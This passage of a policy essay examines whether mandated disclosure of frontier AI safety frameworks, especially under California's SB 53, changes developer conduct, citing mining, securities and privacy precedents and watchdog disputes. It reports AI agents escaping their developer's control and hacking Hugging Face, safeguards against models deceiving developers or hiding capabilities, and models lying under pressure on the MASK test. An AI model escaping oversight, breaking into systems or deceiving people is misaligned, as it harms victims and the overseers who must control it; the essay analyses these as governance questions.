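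The main weakness is that the covered and uncovered mines had different kinds of owners. The Upper Big Branch disaster could have frightened large listed companies, or drawn inspectors' attention to them, more than it affected small private operators, in which case some of the improvement would have happened without the rule. Mines also report their own injuries, and a manager who knows investors will see the total has more reason to leave out a doubtful case. Underreporting probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. Citations, which government inspectors issue, fell by a similar amount, and leaving injuries off a form would not make a mine less productive.

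The evidence that investors drove the improvement in safety is weaker than the evidence for the improvement itself. *Setting Materiality Thresholds For ESG Disclosures* (Olsen, Awuah-Offei and Bumblauskas, 2021) found that the stock market did not react to coal companies' mandatory safety disclosures or to most accidents that killed one miner, and found only limited evidence of a reaction to accidents that killed several. However, the periodic disclosures in this study may bundle many incidents together weeks after they happened, while the larger reactions in the earlier study followed prompt notices of individual events. Managers may also have improved safety because they expected investors to care, whether or not investors did.

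In *Identification and generalizability in accounting research*, a published discussion of the mining study, Glaeser and Guay (2017) ask where else putting information in SEC filings would bring it to more people. A frontier safety framework on a developer's website is like the mine records before 2010, in that it is public but not in the documents investors habitually read. More of them might read it if it were in a financial report. But frontier AI is a fairly demanding case, because the mining companies had to report counts of violations found by a government inspector, and a frontier framework contains nothing comparable.

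### The 1964 extension of securities disclosure

Before 1964, American companies listed on a stock exchange had to file regular financial reports, but most companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers, did not. That year, Congress extended the requirement to the larger over-the-counter companies, so researchers can test whether investors benefit from mandatory reports.

*Mandated Disclosure and Stock Returns*, using a purpose-built database, found a dramatic fall in the volatility of over-the-counter shares, meaning that their returns varied less from one period to the next. The evidence on returns was also consistent with a gain for shareholders. However, the shares did not start to move more independently of one another, which is a little surprising because they should if investors are learning more about each company.

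The study is seriously limited as evidence about managers' conduct. Share prices may have become steadier because investors had less to guess about, even if managers ran their companies exactly as before. Other events that calmed over-the-counter trading in the mid-1960s could also have contributed to the fall in volatility.

Even if disclosure clearly benefited shareholders, that would be weak evidence that it improves AI safety. Shareholders want financial reports because bad management costs them money. Most of the harm from an engineered pandemic would fall on people who own no shares in the AI developer, so its investors have less reason to demand precautions. The mining study is more relevant here because the danger it examined also fell on people other than the investors.

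### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

Supporters of the frontier AI laws have a different answer to the warning about risks that nobody can yet measure, which is to use disclosure to learn how to measure them. That makes the legislature the main reader, and it has power over developers.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned around the time he vetoed SB 1047, argues for "evidence-generating policy". It says that lawmakers in a field such as medicine can often wait for randomised trials, but that the science of testing AI models is too immature to offer anything similar. It recommends that developers publish information about their systems under clear standards, alongside whistleblower protection, independent evaluation of models, and a system for reporting harm after release. It also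 argues that early choices matter because later policy tends to build on them, as happened with the internet. The report takes no position on any particular bill.

The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues applies this reasoning to SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence from companies that public bodies can verify. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and make sure the state hears about serious incidents. They also say the level of detail in frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

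The Carnegie report is not independent support for the California one. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led one and helped write the other. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.

Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* shows what one developer was willing to accept. The two-page outline would require large developers to publish a framework, name an officer responsible for it, publish system cards, and certify that they had followed the framework. They could redact trade secrets and dangerous details with a brief justification. The law would forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and an attorney general could seek civil penalties, although a company would have 30 days to correct a violation. The proposal does not include an outside audit.

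The problem with all of these plans is that the companies choose much of the evidence. Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, gets worrying results on two and describes only the other eight. Every statement could be true, and a legislator would still be misled. The unravelling argument helps to explain why, since silence looks suspicious only to a reader who knows what is missing. Nobody outside the company can tell that two results are absent when each developer picks its own tests, but anyone could if every developer had to run the same ten.

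The California and Carnegie reports both argue that evidence should also come from sources other than the company. Whistleblowers and independent evaluators can reveal what a company leaves out, and incident reports show what happened after release. *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a later chapter of *Full Disclosure*, anticipates systems in which people who use information also supply some of it. Weil and colleagues describe something similar after the Fukushima nuclear accident, when Japanese citizens used cheap sensors to make accurate radiation maps that improved on the government's cruder models.

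Selective evidence also has some value if the reader accounts for how it was selected. A developer usually has little to gain from publishing a bad result, so an admission that its model came close to a dangerous threshold deserves more weight than an assurance that it did not. The exception is a developer that hopes to impress customers with its model's power.

This reply to the objection is good in principle, but it depends on outside sources that current laws only partly provide. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. California found that the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so a law meant to gather evidence about AI risks did not require a report of one of the clearest examples. Lawmakers could fix both problems fairly easily. Agreeing on a common set of tests would be harder but would probably do more to stop companies from choosing their own evidence.

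### The action cycle for a frontier framework

For a frontier safety framework, the action cycle looks like this:

developer publishes → readers understand → readers act → developer notices → developer changes its conduct → risk falls

| Link | What has to happen | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer publishes an accurate account of its practices | The law requires it in California; accuracy unknown |
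| Understanding | Readers find the framework and can judge it | Specialists have time to read every framework; whether they can judge the safeguards is unknown |
| Action | Customers, investors, employees or officials behave differently because of it | Strength unknown |
| Notice | The developer connects their behaviour with its framework | Likely for public criticism; unknown for lost sales or investment |
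| Response | The developer strengthens a safeguard or delays a release | Strength unknown |
| Result | The change makes a catastrophe less likely | Unknown, with no agreed measure |
| Later law | Legislators use the published evidence to write better rules | Illinois has added audits and California is considering binding standards; the part that disclosures played is unknown |

In the mining case, the "action" link was plausible because a fund manager who disliked a company's safety record could sell its shares the same day. Few readers of a frontier framework can respond so easily. A hospital that has built its software around one developer's model would need months to switch, and would do so only if its worries about the framework outweighed the cost and disruption.

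## The case that publication matters because it creates an enforceable promise

On a third view of mandated disclosure, publication matters because it turns a company's description of its own conduct into a promise, and a public official can sue the company for breaking it. A prosecutor can therefore put pressure on a developer without having a contract to cancel or shares to sell. Customers may never open the document, but it is enough for one lawyer in an attorney general's office to read it, perhaps only after something has gone wrong.

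To enforce a company's promise, a prosecutor needs wording definite enough for a court to decide whether the company kept to it, even if that wording is too technical for most people to follow. A disclosure meant to help buyers compare cars, by contrast, needs to be easy to understand.

### The precedent in privacy law

The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, partly fills the gap with an older statute that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises in its privacy policy not to share customers' data and then shares them, the FTC treats the broken promise as deception. In its first internet privacy case, in 1998, it alleged that GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, had told members it would ask permission before sharing their details, then passed them to outside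 companies without asking. In 2014, Snapchat settled an FTC case over its promise that messages would disappear, when recipients had several easy ways to keep them.

Under the FTC's test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would matter to their choice. The agency does not have to show that any customer read the policy and relied on it. The evidence that almost nobody reads privacy policies therefore weakens the case for publication as an enforceable promise much less than it weakens the idea that customers will discipline firms themselves.

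The precedent has limits. A company can reduce its exposure to deception claims by promising little. The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair without relying on any promise, but it must then show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, the company typically agrees to a 20-year order, and the FTC can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle allegations that it had violated a 2012 order. Because most of these cases settle, judges have said little about how definite a promise must be before a company can be found to have broken it.

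### What SB 53 adds to ordinary deception law

SB 53 goes further than the FTC's approach. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, Public.Law's copy of the central part of the act, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If a developer promises outside testing before every release, then skips it once without telling anyone, skipping the test is itself a violation. The state would not have to argue that the promise misled people, as it would under deception law.

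A separate rule prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The rule applies to statements in blog posts and interviews as well as in the framework. If a company also has a voluntary safety policy, that policy may fall outside the duty to comply, but a false statement in it about catastrophic risk would still break the rule.

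A developer has a defence only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim does not qualify. The California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill. As the act is worded, the exception covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely and reasonably misread its own framework might escape liability for saying it had complied but still be liable for failing to comply.

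The act is much less demanding about what a framework must promise, as the Stanford Law School essay objected. It lists ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasted this with the bill that New York's legislature had passed, which would have required reasonable safeguards and told companies to avoid releases posing unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under that bill, the state could have sued a company for following a bad plan. New York's final law follows California's on frameworks, so such a suit is now largely ruled out.

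### February: the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, described it as the first launch the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

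The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that some of those safeguards were missing. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group read the framework as requiring safeguards in case the model itself deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do. OpenAI did not publish a separate compliance framework until May, but the Midas Project argued that SB 53 already bound the company to the commitments in its Preparedness Framework.

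OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in its tests, a judgement its internal Safety Advisory Group supported. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous.

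A court would have had to decide what the promise meant and whether OpenAI's judgement about autonomy was sound. The second question is harder because, even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depended on an ability that the company could not measure well. OpenAI also weakened its position somewhat by explaining its narrower reading in the report it published with the model, so anyone relying on the framework alone learned of that reading only after the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

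*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's essay presenting the Midas Project's findings, describes a similar complaint against Google that month. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". An updated version of its Deep Think mode then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first said that its existing evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones and found the release safe. No independent body can settle such a disagreement before a model goes on sale.

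### July: whether the Hugging Face hack crossed the "Critical" line

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, critics pointed to "Critical", the highest category in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified strong enough safeguards. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

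Calvin thought the internal model seemed to meet the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, also thought it met the definition on a plain reading. But he pointed out that the framework refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that the ones used in the hack may not have included the most serious kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

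That difficulty affects only one of the two ways to qualify. The other depends on whether the strategy was new and whether Hugging Face was well defended, and the framework leaves room to argue about both. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold. It said that the incident was unprecedented, that it was reviewing what happened with help from outside advisers, and that it would publish a technical report.

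Johnston also returned to the February dispute. OpenAI had said the safeguards against a misbehaving model were unnecessary without long-range autonomy. Since these models had reportedly operated on their own for days, he asked where the safeguards were now.

Even if the critics were right, OpenAI might not have broken SB 53. By July it had a separate compliance framework, and Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. If a company puts its stricter promises in a voluntary document, the state may be able to enforce only the promises in the compliance framework.

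### September: the missing risk tiers

OpenAI had published that compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May. It committed the company to assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would assign each model a risk tier from one to three for each danger and apply different safeguards at different tiers.

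In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its Preparedness Framework, and had placed Astra in the Critical category for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project said the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face hack had made most prominent.

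OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the Frontier Governance Framework as explaining how its existing practices fit particular legal requirements. By that description, the Preparedness evaluations might count as the assessments the law requires.

This allegation is stronger than the one in February because anyone can check whether a system card lists a tier. It also rests on SB 53, which requires transparency reports to include assessment results for any model above the computing threshold. OpenAI would have to explain either why it left privately assigned tiers out of the published results or, if it assigned none, how it followed its framework. Its best answer is that the Preparedness evaluations served the same purpose under another name, but that answer is hard to apply to loss of control if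 the Midas Project is right about the missing category.

### November: the Attorney General's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and what it had told the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control but had publicly disclosed only 27.

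The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code provision on public nuisance, which lets officials act against a danger to the community at large. It does not cite SB 53. The nine opening paragraphs don't mention SB 53 either, nor do they mention the Preparedness Framework or the Frontier Governance Framework.

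In those paragraphs Bonta does accuse OpenAI of breaking promises. He alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", though he does not identify those policies in the opening. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later, and then obstructed the state's investigation.

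OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI's steps since July included publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions. He also said the company would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office.

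The state probably had practical reasons to lead with older laws. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state does not have to show a danger on that scale, and a court does not have to decide how much computing power went into a model. That law also covers "unlawful" practices, so the state could use it to bring a claim based on a breach of SB 53.

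The suit supports the broad version of the enforceable-promise view, since a public official is trying to hold a developer to its safety assurances. It gives much less support to the narrower claim that SB 53 made this possible, because California could have sued under the two laws in the caption even if SB 53 had never passed.

Private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law, although only the Attorney General may enforce SB 53. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Much of the complaint's opening consists of the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes very badly.

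### Whether punishing broken promises rewards vague ones

Critics can object that a company can avoid breaking its promises by making them vague. If a developer promises two weeks of outside testing before every release and stops a test after thirteen days, it breaks the law. A rival that promises to involve outsiders "where appropriate" can do no outside testing at all and still argue that it has complied. Enforcement therefore gives companies a reason to write vague promises.

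Companies may also say less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that the ban on misleading statements would discourage developers from discussing catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exception should protect most honest warnings, and the comment includes no evidence that any developer has become less open. But the nonprofits' suit makes the worry more realistic, because their lawyers are using candid remarks as evidence that the companies knew of the danger.

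Comparing privacy policies before and after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would not cleanly test the objection, because the law changed more than companies' liability. American companies have faced liability for breaking their privacy policies since the 1990s, and the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, increased the potential penalties by allowing fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. But it also requires companies to write in plain language and lists many facts they must include. A policy might therefore grow longer because it has more to cover, or become clearer because the law demands clarity, regardless of how much the company's lawyers worry about liability.

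A more informative comparison is between two documents by the same developer, one enforceable under SB 53 and one voluntary. Gallagher makes this comparison for Anthropic and finds the compliance framework much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The objection predicts this difference. However, The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and a company might write a thin compliance document simply because the statute requires little.

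Other evidence suggests that liability is only part of the explanation. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central commitment of its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to keep that commitment, so fear of enforcement is an unlikely reason for dropping it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Gallagher attributes the change mainly to competition, since a pause would have let rivals pull ahead.

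OpenAI's documents, by contrast, show that a developer facing liability can still make a specific promise. Its compliance framework has a definite system of tiers and a loss-of-control category, which the Midas Project says is missing from its voluntary framework. But the September allegation was possible only because OpenAI had made a specific promise, and a cautious lawyer might now recommend removing the tiers.

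Breaches of a precise promise are easier to spot, even when no law enforces it. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the rule did not apply to it because it was designed for coding. Outsiders could see the conflict from that one score, whereas in Google's case they had to argue about what counts as a "material" improvement.

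The objection is therefore plausible, and how these disputes have gone shows why developers would respond to the incentive. But there is little direct evidence yet that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring certain promises, so that companies couldn't escape liability by omitting them. Gallagher suggests borrowing from accounting, where an independent expert body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. That would move the law away from pure disclosure.

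### The fine compared with the cost of a delay

SB 53's penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. The bill once allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to the California Assembly's *SB 53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025), but amendments cut the maximum to $1 million per violation. Gallagher doubts that a fine of that size will deter companies as large as OpenAI or Anthropic.

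Here is an illustration. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, close to the rate Gallagher reports for Anthropic in early 2026. The other business figures are invented. A new model would add 5 percent to revenue, or $1 billion a year, and adding a promised safeguard would delay its release by four weeks. If the state has a 50 percent chance of catching the breach and winning the maximum fine for one violation:

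Cost of delay: $1 billion × 4/52 ≈ $77 million

Expected fine: 0.5 × $1 million = $0.5 million

The delay costs about 150 times as much as the expected fine. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, it would equal only about nine hours of the extra revenue. The delay could cost less if customers bought the model a month later, or more if they went to a rival for good. The fine could also be higher if a court found several violations. But the assumptions would have to be wrong by a very large factor before the fine alone made it worth waiting.

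Other costs of being caught could change the decision. In this example, the developer would need to expect about $153 million in further losses if the state caught it, because a 50 percent chance of losing $154 million in total is an expected loss of $77 million, which equals the cost of the delay.

Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law could come closer to that figure than SB 53's, despite being only $2,500 per violation, because California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled. Four hundred violations would total $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation, and 100,000 would total $250 million for each defendant. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. An order that slowed testing or releases for months could cost more than any of the fines.

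Lawsuits also bring scrutiny from other states. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers about the breach (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm from its chatbot when California filed, according to Boone. Florida alleges that the company deceived the public about its product's dangers (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Each investigation takes up staff and managers' time and can force a company to hand over internal documents that reveal other broken assurances.

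Most of these consequences, however, followed actual or alleged harm. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of skipping a safeguard. Nobody had been hurt, and the Attorney General's office declined to comment. The state announced its investigation only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. A developer deciding whether to keep an inconvenient promise may therefore expect serious consequences only if skipping the safeguard leads to harm, and it probably released the model because it thought harm was unlikely.

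## Researchers, journalists, insurers, investors and rivals as readers

California sued OpenAI only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Readers outside government can object much earlier, as soon as a developer publishes a framework or releases a model that seems to violate it. But they cannot fine the developer, so their influence depends on how much the developer minds a bad grade, a hostile article, a higher insurance premium or a lost sale.

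### Researchers who grade developers

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of an index that grades AI companies on how open they are about their main models. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers said they wanted to encourage developers to share more. Each edition has 100 one-point criteria, such as whether a company discloses how much energy it used in training. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

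The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that grading can change what developers disclose. The researchers based the first edition on what companies had already published, but for the next they asked companies to submit reports covering every criterion, and fourteen did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that these companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 criteria. Average scores rose in all three parts of the index: the data and computing behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). There is little doubt that the request caused the rise, because the companies released the information after the researchers asked for it.

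A year later, many companies had lost interest. The researchers approached 23 for the 2025 edition, and only seven agreed to submit reports. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

The 2025 test was also harder, so the averages cannot show how much less open the companies became. Wan and colleagues kept only nine criteria unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They stopped giving credit for empty answers, such as saying that a language model can do "text generation". They also had to find the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies, and may have missed some. The fall in participation is better evidence that companies became less open, because it does not depend on the scoring. The case of AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, is also better evidence.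 It was among the highest scorers, yet in 2025 it left out the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model, all of which it had published in 2024.

Contact with the researchers still made a difference in 2025. They sent every company its provisional score and invited a reply, and the average rose by nearly ten points before publication. Some of that increase came from clearing up misunderstandings. But Wan and colleagues also credit the index with new disclosures about how companies protect their model weights, a subject that safety frameworks cover. Of sixteen companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their weights, eleven had published nothing about it by the end of 2024, according to earlier research. In the 2025 index, eight of thirteen companies described their measures. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures are only roughly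 comparable.

These are all changes in what companies say, and a developer that starts describing how it protects its model weights may be protecting them exactly as it did before.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on conduct and planning as well as openness, and it covers their safety frameworks directly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026 and had seven outside experts grade it. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by other researchers, examines frameworks even more closely, scoring each one against 65 criteria.

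There is little evidence that grades have made any developer safer. Meta rose from a D to a D+ after the previous edition and published a more detailed framework, but the Future of Life Institute itself observes that developers were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. xAI fell from a D to an F and did not return the institute's survey. Over roughly the same period, the four highest-ranked companies all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

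The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, is more positive. He told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half of the companies now take part (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). He may be right, but he has an interest in thinking so, and filling in a questionnaire takes a company very little effort.

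A developer can also dismiss a grade by questioning the graders. Axios notes that several of the experts share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies like itself that release their model weights and let customers add their own controls. The institute concedes that it must assume companies report truthfully, and that it cannot assess what they spend on protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it.

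### Watchdogs and the press

A complaint that a particular release broke a particular promise is harder to dismiss. The Midas Project publishes such complaints on a dashboard called Watchtower, which records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Its staff compare the wording of a policy with what the company has released, and in Google's case they also questioned the company and published its answers. The group had earlier tracked the promises that sixteen companies made in Seoul and reported that most of the companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept them (The Midas Project, 2025).

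#### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's rule on honesty was unusually easy to check. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK test asks a model a question neutrally, then puts it under pressure to lie, and compares the answers. Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model that xAI released a week later, was well over that limit.

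The condition contained no exception for coding models. xAI argued in the model card that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, its main model, and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The watchdog AI Lab Watch quotes this defence in its post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with a coding agent, which takes actions by itself, than with a chatbot. That seems right, and xAI had put the threshold in the loss-of-control part of its framework.

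The Information, a technology news site, was the first to report the violation in the press, in the week that Governor Newsom signed SB 53. It credits AI Lab Watch with pointing out the violation, though the Midas Project lists the case on its dashboard. Such findings often reach the press this way, with a specialist comparing two technical documents and posting the discrepancy online, and a reporter picking it up as an example of a wider story.

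xAI does not seem to have changed much in response. AI Lab Watch wrote about a week after its original post that the company had not replied. That December, in the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, xAI (2025) kept the same threshold and added no exception for coding models. It also repeated its assurance that its models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings. According to Gallagher, a later model called Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit.

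The criticism may have made xAI more careful to pass its own test. The result may also have been luck, or the company could have adjusted the model until it passed. Either way, a model that lies 49 percent of the time under pressure is hardly safer than one that lies 51 percent of the time. The watchdogs could show that xAI had broken its rule, but they could not make it adopt a better one. The company has since issued another version of its framework, dated June 2026 (xAI (2026)).

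#### Google's Deep Think release

The complaint about Google was harder to prove. Google had defended the updated Deep Think mode by saying that it ran on Gemini 3 Pro. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. If so, the public had used a new frontier model for a week while Google pointed to the evaluation of the previous one.

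Google's own documents do not settle the matter. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model, which fits the company's account. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) presents the newer model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks. That makes the Midas Project's inference plausible, since the updated Deep Think mode had more than doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on a reasoning test. Outsiders can compare a published score with a published limit, but they cannot see which model a product runs on.

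Google mentioned its additional safety evaluations only when the Midas Project followed up, so the questions did bring out some new information. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists a new version of its framework from April 2026, two months later, but the timing alone does not show that the complaint prompted the revision.

#### What reporters obtain

Journalists have also found breaches themselves, mostly where a company failed to publish something it had promised. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson had told the magazine on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later.

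Google eventually published a card, which British lawmakers called "minimal" in a letter that August. They accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that it would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. In a reply quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google DeepMind said it was keeping its commitments and that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5. Nearly five months of public pressure had therefore helped to produce a thin card and useful confirmation of government testing.

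xAI's first model card has a similar history. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Grok 4 without a public safety report. xAI published its first model card the next month, together with its full framework. Press coverage may have hurried it along, but the framework was already six months late by xAI's own timetable, so the company might have published in August anyway.

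In all of these cases, the developers that responded did so by publishing a document or answering a question. No account describes a company withdrawing a model or delaying a release. Reporters and watchdogs probably have more effect when someone more powerful reads their work, as the British lawmakers seem to have done.

### Insurers

An insurer could influence a developer without publicity, by charging a careless developer more for cover or refusing to cover it. The insurer would want to know how likely the developer is to cause harm that leads to a claim, and the developer's framework is one obvious place to look.

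The available evidence on insurers comes from nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI liability, cites a multi-year study of the nuclear industry which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators on how well they manage risk overall, and less on whether they meet the regulatory minimum. Judges, lawyers and insurers told the study's researchers that good documentation can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. This does not establish whether insurers of AI developers consult published frameworks. They may prefer to send a confidential questionnaire, which a developer seeking insurance has good reason to answer.

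Frameworks could still matter to insurers because of how American courts decide negligence. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, if one AI developer's framework describes an inexpensive precaution, a victim's lawyer could argue that another developer should have taken it. An insurer that expects to pay for such lawsuits would have a reason to read the whole industry's frameworks.

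Insurance is much less suited to catastrophes, because a policy pays only up to a limit. Suppose a developer has a policy that pays at most $100 million, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes $10 billion of damage:

Expected damage: $10 billion × 0.001 = $10 million a year

Expected payout: $100 million × 0.001 = $0.1 million a year

A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $5 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $50,000. If it cost $1 million a year, it would be worth having, yet the insurer could not offer a discount big enough to pay for it. The nuclear industry has the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps operators' liability at the most insurance they can buy, and an accident can do far more damage than that. Insurers are therefore more likely to press AI developers about frequent, moderate losses, such as data breaches,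 than about the catastrophes that frameworks are meant to prevent.

### Investors and business customers

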